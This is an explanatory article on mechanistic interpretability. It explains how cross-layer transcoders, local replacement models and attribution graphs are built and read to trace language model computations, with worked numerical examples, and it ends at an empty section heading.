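# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing: how they explain language model outputs, and what they assume about concepts

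## Background: how a transformer computes, and what features and circuits are

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output on a particular prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains neural networks' behaviour by studying their internal computations. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for pieces of the model's internal activity and whose arrows stand for the effect of one piece on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and several other groups have since rebuilt it for openly available models. Reading an attribution graph requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, gets from a prompt to a next word, and some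 care with the words "feature" and "circuit", each of which researchers have used in more than one sense.

### From a prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a competent model continues with "Austin". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For simplicity, we can treat each word here as one token, which gives eight positions. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

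The layers then add to it. A standard transformer layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and if h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h″ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step that comes before each part.) Nothing in these equations overwrites h. At any depth, therefore, the residual stream is the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, and this is what lets a researcher ask how much each component contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it.

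The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a template, its row of W₁, and adds its column of W₂ to the output if the match is good enough.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position, "in", with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result for "Austin" is the logit of "Austin", and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. A model with no layers would have to predict the next token from "in" alone. Elhage and colleagues show that the best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". To predict "Austin", a model has to move information about Dallas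 from the fourth position to the eighth, and only attention moves information between positions.

In one simple account of the prompt, an MLP layer adds something that stands for Texas at "Dallas", attention carries it to "in", and a later MLP layer there adds something that raises the logit of "Austin". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report a trace of this prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The trace contained a "Texas" step followed by a "say Austin" step, but it also contained shortcut paths that went straight from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account describes only part of the graph.

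### Where to look and what to copy

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. The query-key part sets where the head looks. From the residual stream at "in" it computes a query vector, and from "in" and every earlier position it computes a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after softmax, give weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The output-value part sets what the head copies. It multiplies the residual stream at each source position by a fixed matrix M, and the head then adds up the results in proportion to the weights. If the pattern at "in" puts 0.7 on "Dallas" and 0.3 on "capital", the head writes

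0.7 · M · x(Dallas) + 0.3 · M · x(capital)

into the residual stream at "in", where x stands for the residual stream at the position named.

A mistake that Elhage and colleagues found in models with a single attention layer shows that a head's query-key and output-value parts do separate jobs. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key part matches "in" or "at" with the earlier "keep". The output-value part receives only "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last.

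Elhage and colleagues use this separation by running the model once to record all attention patterns, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model with attention layers but no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so one can split them exactly into contributions. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the second run can't show why the head attended to "Dallas". Circuit tracing also freezes attention patterns and has the same limitation.

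### Neurons, directions and superposition

With attention frozen, the MLP layers remain to be explained. Their neurons are the obvious units to use, and some do have one clear meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some respond to curves of one orientation and others to dog heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no visible property. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually. In language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

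A concept need not sit on one neuron, however. It can be a direction, that is, a particular combination of many neurons or of many coordinates of the residual stream. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen", as though the space had one direction for royalty and another for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the general definition. A representation is linear if every concept i has a fixed direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is a sum

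x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

in which xᵢ is the strength of concept i on the present input. One can then estimate the strength of a concept by projecting the activations onto its direction, and one can strengthen the concept by adding more of the direction. For the residual stream some such view is unavoidable, because its single coordinates have no special standing: one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same model.

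Representing concepts as directions could also explain polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. To see when this occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to pass five properties of unequal importance through two dimensions. When most properties were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

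Superposition works well only for concepts that seldom occur together. Suppose a network represents five properties as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If one property is present at strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 and those for the two far corners are −0.81, although none of the four is present. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small threshold removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right answer. But if two properties that are not neighbours appear together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent property between them is 0.62. Olah and colleagues had seen something like superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car neuron and the next layer spreads the car information over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

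It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats both linear directions and superposition as hypotheses. Linear classifiers and interventions along single directions have worked for many concepts, which supports the view that *some* concepts are directions. But the survey also lists representations that are not well described as linear, and it cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition would therefore lead us to expect polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. Similarly, steering a model along a direction does not show that the model represents the concept only as that direction. The survey makes this point about refusal, where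 a known direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that matter for refusal may remain unidentified.

### A dictionary of sparse features

If concepts are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. They do this by training a dictionary, which is a list of units, usually far longer than the number of dimensions, of which only a few may be active on any one token. In circuit tracing, a *feature* is one of these units. Older writing uses the word more loosely. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions, including any human-understandable property of the input, and provisionally settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A unit of a trained dictionary counts as a feature in circuit tracing even if it doesn't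 match any property that the model uses.

Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a feature has

- encoder vector (1, 0, 1), with an offset of −1
- decoder vector (0, 3, 1)

On the input (2, 1, 1), the dot product with the encoder vector is 3. Adding the offset of −1 gives 2, which is positive, so the feature is active with activation 2 and writes 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (0, 6, 2). On the input (0, 4, 0.5), the dot product is 0.5. Adding the offset gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature writes nothing. The dictionary's output is the sum of what all its active features write, plus a constant.

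The target for that output depends on the kind of dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild its own input from a few active features, so given (2, 1, 1), it should return something close to (2, 1, 1). A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer, so given the same input, it should return whatever the MLP layer returns. If the MLP's true output is (0, 6, 3), the feature above, acting alone and with no added constant, misses by (0, 0, 1). Training reduces the squared size of this error plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty keeps most features inactive. An SAE feature therefore describes part of the model's state at one place. A transcoder feature is one step of a substitute computation, and its input and output may well represent different things. For example, it could detect signs of Dallas and output a representation of Texas.

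### Why transcoders suit the study of circuits

The case for the transcoder goes back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. Suppose we train one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and want to know how a feature of the first affects a feature of the second. The effect has to pass through the MLP's neurons. A typical SAE feature is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and which of them are active changes from input to input. We can measure the effect on a single input and find, say, that a feature for Polish surnames switched on the later feature. But we can't tell from that measurement whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature might be active on another input while the later feature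 is not.

A transcoder goes around the MLP's neurons. Its features write straight into the residual stream, and transcoder features in later layers read from it. At one token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Suppose the later feature has the encoder vector (0, 0.5, 1). Its dot product with (0, 3, 1) is 2.5, so with an activation of 2 the contribution is 5. The 2.5 comes from the weights and is the same for every input, so only the activation depends on the prompt. When the two features sit at different positions, the contribution also passes through the output-value part of an attention head and is scaled by the attention weight. Only the direct link stays fixed, and whether the later feature becomes active still depends on everything else that writes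 along its encoder vector.

A feature's meaning can sometimes be inferred from the model's weights alone, without running any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature represents surnames, mainly Polish ones.

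They also checked whether the gain made features harder to interpret. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at the same layer of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, and judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four SAE features. The remaining eight in each group were doubtful. Samples this small support only the conclusion that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable. The test also covers only what a feature reads, because a feature's activation depends on its encoder vector. It doesn't show how well people can interpret what a transcoder feature *writes*, which matters just as much in a circuit. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use a later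 variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of several MLP layers.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

Olah and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a piece of the network itself, whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. The car detector in InceptionV1 has connections that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and these connections are the same for every image. Claims about such a circuit can be tested directly, because someone who understands it should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited.

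The word "circuit" now covers much more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines circuits as sparse subgraphs of a model's computational graph that explain how it implements a specific behaviour. It adds that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure success. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the nodes can be attention heads, MLP neurons or channels of an image network, depending on the chosen level of detail. Barez and colleagues divide this work into two lines of research. The first looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a set of prompts. The second, which includes attribution graphs, studies how features interact to produce the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show how a model computed 57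 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

An arrow in an attribution graph keeps part of its older meaning, since it contains a fixed weight multiplied by an activation specific to one prompt. But the weight connects features from a dictionary that researchers trained after the language model, and the path no longer includes the model's own MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues correct their substitute for the language model on each prompt so that its outputs match the original's exactly, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. If a graph has an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin", what must be true for a researcher to conclude that the first concept caused the second in the language model itself?

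## The replacement model that stands in for the language model

Whether the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" describes the language model depends on how the dictionary replaces the MLP layers and how closely it approximates them. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which extends Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder from one MLP layer to all of them at once.

### How a cross-layer transcoder computes

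A CLT has one group of features for each layer of the language model. The features of layer ℓ read the residual stream at that layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, at one token position. Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature, so the product gives one number per feature, its pre-activation. JumpReLU then removes the weak ones:

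JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Every feature has its own positive threshold θ, which training adjusts. An ordinary ReLU can also set weak pre-activations to zero, but only if we subtract something from all of them. In the previous section, the example feature's offset of −1 turned a dot product of 0.5 into an activation of 0, but it also reduced a dot product of 3 to an activation of 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the 0.5 to zero and leaves the 3 unchanged.

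The CLT's estimate of what the MLP layer at ℓ adds to the residual stream is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

The matrix W_dec(1→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors with which the features of layer 1 write to the MLP output of layer ℓ. A feature of layer 1 in a three-layer model therefore has three decoder vectors, and a feature of layer 3 has one. Suppose that two features are active:

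- a layer-1 feature with activation 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) for layers 1, 2 and 3
- a layer-2 feature with activation 1 and decoder vectors (2, 0) and (0, −1) for layers 2 and 3

The estimates are then ŷ(1) = (2, 0), ŷ(2) = (0, 2) + (2, 0) = (2, 2) and ŷ(3) = (0, 6) + (0, −1) = (0, 5). The layer-1 feature, which is computed from the residual stream at layer 1, contributes (0, 6) to the estimate of the third MLP output. The language model has no such connection, because its third MLP layer reads only the residual stream at layer 3.

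Ameisen and colleagues accept this difference because it makes the circuits simpler. Language models often strengthen the same piece of information over successive layers. A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each covering one MLP layer, needs a separate feature for every repetition, whereas a CLT can represent them all with one feature.

### What training rewards

Training changes the encoder vectors, thresholds and decoder vectors while the language model stays fixed. It minimises the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error,

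L_MSE = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

where y(ℓ) is the true output of the MLP at layer ℓ, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The other is the sparsity penalty,

L_sparsity = λ · Σ over layers ℓ and features i of tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

In this formula, aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and W_dec,i(ℓ) is the vector formed by joining all of that feature's decoder vectors end to end. The length of this vector times the activation measures how much the feature writes in total. Without the length, training could lower the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the decoder vectors, which would leave the output unchanged. The researchers choose the constants λ, which sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy, and c, which sets how quickly the tanh function levels off at 1.

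With c = 4, the penalty is 0.38λ for a feature that writes with strength 0.1, 0.96λ for strength 0.5, and 1.00λ for strength 5, so it comes close to counting the active features. Earlier dictionaries used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activation. According to an older post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an L1 penalty makes activations smaller as well as rarer. The tanh penalty does little to shrink activations that are already strong. It also favours features that span layers, because five strong features that repeat the same information in five layers add about 5λ to the penalty, while one feature that writes to all five adds about λ.

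The threshold θ is difficult to train. Moving it slightly changes nothing unless a pre-activation lies exactly at θ, so the ordinary gradient can't be used to adjust it. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the workaround that Anthropic's team used for sparse autoencoders and related dictionaries, and Ameisen and colleagues refer to that setup for their own training. When a pre-activation falls within a window around the threshold, training replaces the true slope with an invented one. Another small penalty pushes inactive features back towards their thresholds, because many would otherwise never activate again. Training starts with λ at zero and roughly 10,000 features active per token, then raises λ steadily until the end. Conerly and colleagues present these methods as working notes and haven't tested every choice separately.

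Training rewards a close match that uses few active features. Neither loss depends on whether a person can interpret a feature, or on whether the features pass information along the same route as the language model's neurons. Researchers looked at the features after training and found that many are interpretable.

### How well the dictionaries of March 2025 performed

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. For 18L, they used up to 10 million features and about 3 billion training tokens. The largest dictionary had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku, they used up to 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens, and reached an error of 21.7% with 235 active features. Haiku's error was almost twice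 as high, although its dictionary had three times as many features and more of them were active per token.

The counts of 88 and 235 active features per token depend on the sparsity penalty, so they don't measure how many concepts the two models use per token. Ameisen and colleagues set the penalty to get counts in the low hundreds, because early trials suggested that such counts gave interpretable graphs. For Haiku they raised the penalty as the dictionaries grew, since the number of active features would otherwise have risen. A weaker penalty would have given a lower error and more crowded graphs.

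A low average error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary can replace the MLP layers. To test whether it can, Ameisen and colleagues ran the language model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's estimate, while attention worked as usual. They call this the replacement model. During training, the features always read the original model's residual stream, but in the replacement model they read one that already contains the errors of all earlier layers. The features therefore have to work on inputs unlike those they were trained on.

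With the largest 18L dictionary, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. PLTs with the same total number of features did worse. The prompts were random samples of pretraining-style text, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

The confidence limit makes the test harder. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and a crude substitute would get many of them right. Including them would probably have raised the score without adding much information. When the original model has low confidence in its top token, though, a small error can put the second most likely token first, so some of the mismatches may be slight.

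The test keeps only the prompts where 18L predicts correctly, so the replacement model matches 18L on these prompts whenever it gives the right answer. A different language model of similar ability would also match 18L on a fair share of them, simply because both had learned English. Matches on 18L's mistakes would be the best evidence of imitation, since two models are less likely to agree on a particular wrong token by accident, but the test leaves those out. The 50% therefore shows that the features retain a good deal of what the MLP layers contribute to prediction, but it can't show how much of the agreement comes from computing in the same way.

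### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the language model on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. The steps for the Dallas prompt are as follows.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and position, record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the true MLP outputs y(ℓ).
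2. Run the CLT on the residual stream from this same run, and record its estimates ŷ(ℓ).
3. Subtract to get the error e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) at every layer and position.
4. Build a model in which attention uses the recorded patterns, normalisation uses the recorded denominators, and each MLP output is ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ). The features still compute ŷ(ℓ) from the residual stream, but e(ℓ) is now a constant.

The formulas in the previous section left out a rescaling step. Before each attention part and each MLP layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, the normalisation denominator. If we simplify by using length as the measure, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an earlier component wrote the (0, 4) and we remove it, the remaining vector (3, 0) has length 3 and becomes (1, 0). The first coordinate changes from 0.6 to 1, although the component never wrote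 to it. With the denominator frozen at 5, the result is (0.6, 0), and each component's contribution stays separate from the others. Freezing the attention patterns also keeps contributions separate when information moves between positions.

After these steps, the only nonlinear operations left are the features' thresholds. The pre-activation of "say Austin" is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and errors, so each arrow in a graph can have a definite number.

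The outputs match because each layer receives the same residual stream in both models. Both models start from the same token vectors, and with the recorded patterns and denominators, the first attention part gives the same output as in the original run. The first layer's features therefore receive the same input as in step 2 and give the same ŷ(1), and adding e(1) turns this into y(1). The second layer then starts from the same residual stream in both models. The same argument applies to each later layer, so every activation and every logit matches the original exactly.

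But the argument works for any estimate ŷ, not just the CLT's, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y. Even a dictionary of random features would do. If we delete every feature, so that ŷ(ℓ) is zero everywhere, the errors become the full MLP outputs and the model still predicts "Austin" with exactly the original probability.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let T be the strength of "Texas" in the residual stream and C the strength of "capital", and suppose that an MLP layer in the original model promotes "Austin" by

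y = ReLU(T + C − 1)

so that it needs both. Suppose the dictionary has a single feature here, which reads only T and writes 0.9 · T. On a prompt where T and C are both 1, the true output is 1, the feature writes 0.9, and the error is 0.1. The local replacement model adds them up and gets 1, as it must. Now set C to 0. The original model's output falls to 0, but the local replacement model still gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, because its feature never depended on "capital" and the error is a constant. A graph would show "Texas" as the cause of "Austin" with almost nothing unexplained, and it would have missed half of the mechanism.

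Better reconstruction alone wouldn't solve this. Suppose the feature writes 1 · T, and T and C always have the same strength in the training text, either 0 or 1. The dictionary then has no error on any training example but is still wrong about what happens when "Texas" occurs without "capital". Ameisen and colleagues point out more generally that a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original model's. They hope that varied training text and the requirement to match every layer separately make this less likely. They also compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. To find out whether the replacement model and the original share a mechanism, one has to change something inside both and compare the effects.

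An error enters the graph as a node with no causes of its own, so larger errors leave more of the computation unexplained, even though they don't affect the match. The local replacement model is valid for only one prompt. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", we have to record the attention patterns, denominators and errors again.

### Open dictionaries and tools

Outside researchers can make little use of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features because they have no access to the model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for openly available models, with a web interface on Neuronpedia where anyone can generate a graph without writing code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which combines a language model with existing transcoders, computes the graph, and lets the user change feature activations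 to test a hypothesis. The library doesn't train transcoders. The paper reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion. For Gemma-2-2B, it recommends a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 15 GB of memory, which free online services offer. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, but the library can run in this much memory because it keeps their decoder vectors on disk until it needs them.

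CLTs are large because of their cross-layer design. For a model with 16 layers, a PLT set has 16 decoder matrices. A CLT has a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which makes 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a CLT with 65,536 features per layer has about 18 billion parameters in its decoders alone, while the model itself has little more than 1 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a GPU widely used for AI training. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times the training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. They add that CLTs do at least as well as PLTs for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features in total to reach a given quality.

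Most of the open dictionaries for larger models are nevertheless PLTs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest (270 million and 1 billion). To save time, they started each multi-layer dictionary from features of single-layer ones, leaving out features of later layers that closely resembled one they had already taken. Many of their transcoders also have a skip connection, a learned matrix that carries part of the MLP's input straight to its output. This lowers the reconstruction error for a given number of active features in both PLTs and CLTs, but some of what the MLP layer does then passes through a matrix that nobody can label.

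Larger CLTs are possible despite the compute they require. In May 2026, the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, which belongs to a fork of the library, listed a CLT for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. It also listed CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and PLTs for the Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 families. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a CLT for a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens and used a plain ReLU for simplicity.

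Anthropic has not released its own training code, but other groups, including EleutherAI, have published code for training CLTs. Researchers who used this code still needed separate tools to label the features and compute graphs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (March 2026) published a library that combines all three steps. To demonstrate it, they trained the Llama-3.2-1B dictionary whose size is given above. Training used 300 million tokens of text, about a fiftieth of what Ameisen and colleagues used for Haiku, and took 17 hours on eight H100s (136 GPU-hours). The recorded activations for this much text fill about 20 terabytes before compression, and the compression the library offers introduces an error of 12.5% into the stored values.

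Draye and colleagues report that their dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. If they normalise errors as Ameisen and colleagues do, this is close to the result for Haiku and clearly below that for 18L. They also report a replacement score of 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens, while the rest starts at an error. Training directly for this score gave unstable and noisy results, so they continue to train on reconstruction error.

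## How an attribution graph is computed and read

We need the attribution graph to interpret a replacement score of 0.8. Each edge, drawn as an arrow, has a number that measures one node's direct contribution to another.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- A token node stands for the starting vector of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one position.
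- An error node stands for the part of an MLP output, at one layer and position, that the features failed to rebuild.
- An output node stands for the logit of one possible next token.

A feature has one node for each position where it is active. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every chain of causes in the graph starts at one of them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give output nodes to the most likely next tokens, using as many as they need to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten.

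For an edge from a feature s to a feature t, the weight is

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ over layers ℓ from ℓₛ to ℓₜ − 1 of [J(ℓ) dₛ(ℓ)] · eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which s writes to the MLP output of layer ℓ, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum stops one layer before ℓₜ because t reads the residual stream before the MLP of its own layer writes to it. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change at one place in a network for a small change at another. It converts what s writes at layer ℓ into what arrives where t reads.

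Ameisen and colleagues compute this Jacobian with stop-gradients, which hold the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators constant. The output of s can then reach t only through the residual stream, which carries it forward at the same position, and the output-value parts of attention heads, which copy it to later positions. J(ℓ) adds up all the routes that combine these steps. It leaves out routes through other features, because those features have their own nodes and edges.

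The layer-1 feature from the previous section has activation 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) for layers 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a layer-3 feature at the same position has the encoder vector (1, 2). The layer-1 feature contributes 2 × [(1, 0) + (0, 1)] = (2, 2) to its input, so the edge weight, ignoring the denominators, is (2, 2) · (1, 2) = 6. The decoder vector (0, 3) is left out because it is added to the output of layer 3, after the layer-3 feature reads its input. If the layer-3 feature is instead at a later position, the contribution has to pass through attention. With one attention head in layer 3 that attends to the earlier position with weight 0.5 and copies the vector otherwise unchanged, the contribution is 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1, 1) and the edge weight is 3.

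Software computes all of a target node's incoming edges with a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The pass starts with the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads, and gives a vector for every earlier point in the model. The weight of the edge from a source is the dot product of what the source writes and the vector at the point where it writes. For an output node, the pass starts with the token's stored vector minus the average over the vocabulary, so the edge weight measures how much a source contributes to this token's score relative to the average token's.

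The computation needed grows with the number of active features, so Hanna and Ameisen trace back from only the 7,500 most influential. On Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, each graph took them between a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Why the incoming edges add up exactly

With attention patterns and denominators frozen, every contribution reaches a feature t through fixed matrices, which act on each term of a sum separately. The pre-activation of t is therefore

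hₜ = Σ over all sources s of A(s→t)

with nothing left over. (If a dictionary uses constant offsets, these enter the sum as well.) *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post on the method, checks this on a toy CLT with eight layers and 96 features per layer. The largest gap between a pre-activation and the sum of its edges was about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The algebra guarantees this result, so the check shows that the formulas are right and has no bearing on how well a CLT describes a language model.

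The edge weights are exact only up to the pre-activation, because JumpReLU then determines whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 2 from another feature and 1 from an error node. The total is 3, so the feature is active. Removing either input would lower the total to 1 or 2, which is below the threshold, and the feature would no longer contribute anything downstream. The edge weights of 2 and 1 don't show this, because they only divide up the total on this prompt. Predicting the effect of a change also requires knowing the threshold.

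### From edges to influence

An edge covers only direct effects, and a feature may matter mainly because of what it sets off. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues add up the effects along all paths from a node to the output. A small graph shows how it works:

- feature A receives 3 from a token
- feature B receives 2 from A and 1 from an error node
- the logit receives 1.5 from B and 0.5 from A

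Start by dividing each edge by the total input of the node it enters. Feature A then gets all of its input from the token. Feature B gets 2/3 from A and 1/3 from the error node, and the logit gets 3/4 from B and 1/4 from A. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it:

- A → logit: 1/4
- A → B → logit: 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2
- error → B → logit: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

A's influence on the logit is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, and the error node's is 0.25. The token's influence is also 0.75, because all of A's input comes from the token. The influences of all the nodes add up to more than 1, because each path counts toward every node on it. The influences of the starting points, here the token and the error node, add up to exactly 1.

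A real graph has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra can sum them all. Let N be the matrix of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then N² contains the total strength of all paths with two edges, N³ of those with three, and so on. The influence matrix is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. (Ameisen and colleagues write this as B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, but here A and B are already features.) Infinite series of this kind can diverge. This one can't, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and no path can return to where it began. In the small graph the longest path has three edges, so N⁴ and all higher powers are zero. With several output nodes, a node's influence is the average over them, weighted by the probability of each token.

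Before normalising, Ameisen and colleagues replace every weight with its absolute value. Otherwise the shares could become meaningless. For example, if a node receives inputs of 5 and −4, its total input is 1, so the inputs' shares would be 500% and −400%. But without signs, influence doesn't show whether a node supports or suppresses another. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit, and both count as influence.

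Two paths can even cancel out. Change A's direct edge to the logit from 0.5 to −1. Through B, A still contributes two thirds of 1.5, which is 1, so its net contribution to the logit is now zero. Its influence, however, rises slightly:

0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

A high influence score therefore means that much of the computation passes through a node, while the signed edges show the direction of the node's effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one could set negative weights to zero instead, but the scores would then leave out suppression.

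Influence can also be used to compare many graphs without reading each one. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" will follow. They measured how much of the flow from the prompt to the logits passes through features for the planned word. This share tended to be larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to, while on prompts that call for "a" the difference was weaker and reversed. The share was never large, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the flow passes through features that recognise the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. Such features help explain why the logit of "an" is high, but not why it is higher than the logit of "a". To study that choice, a user of Hanna and colleagues' library can compute a graph for the difference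 between the two logits.

### Replacement and completeness scores

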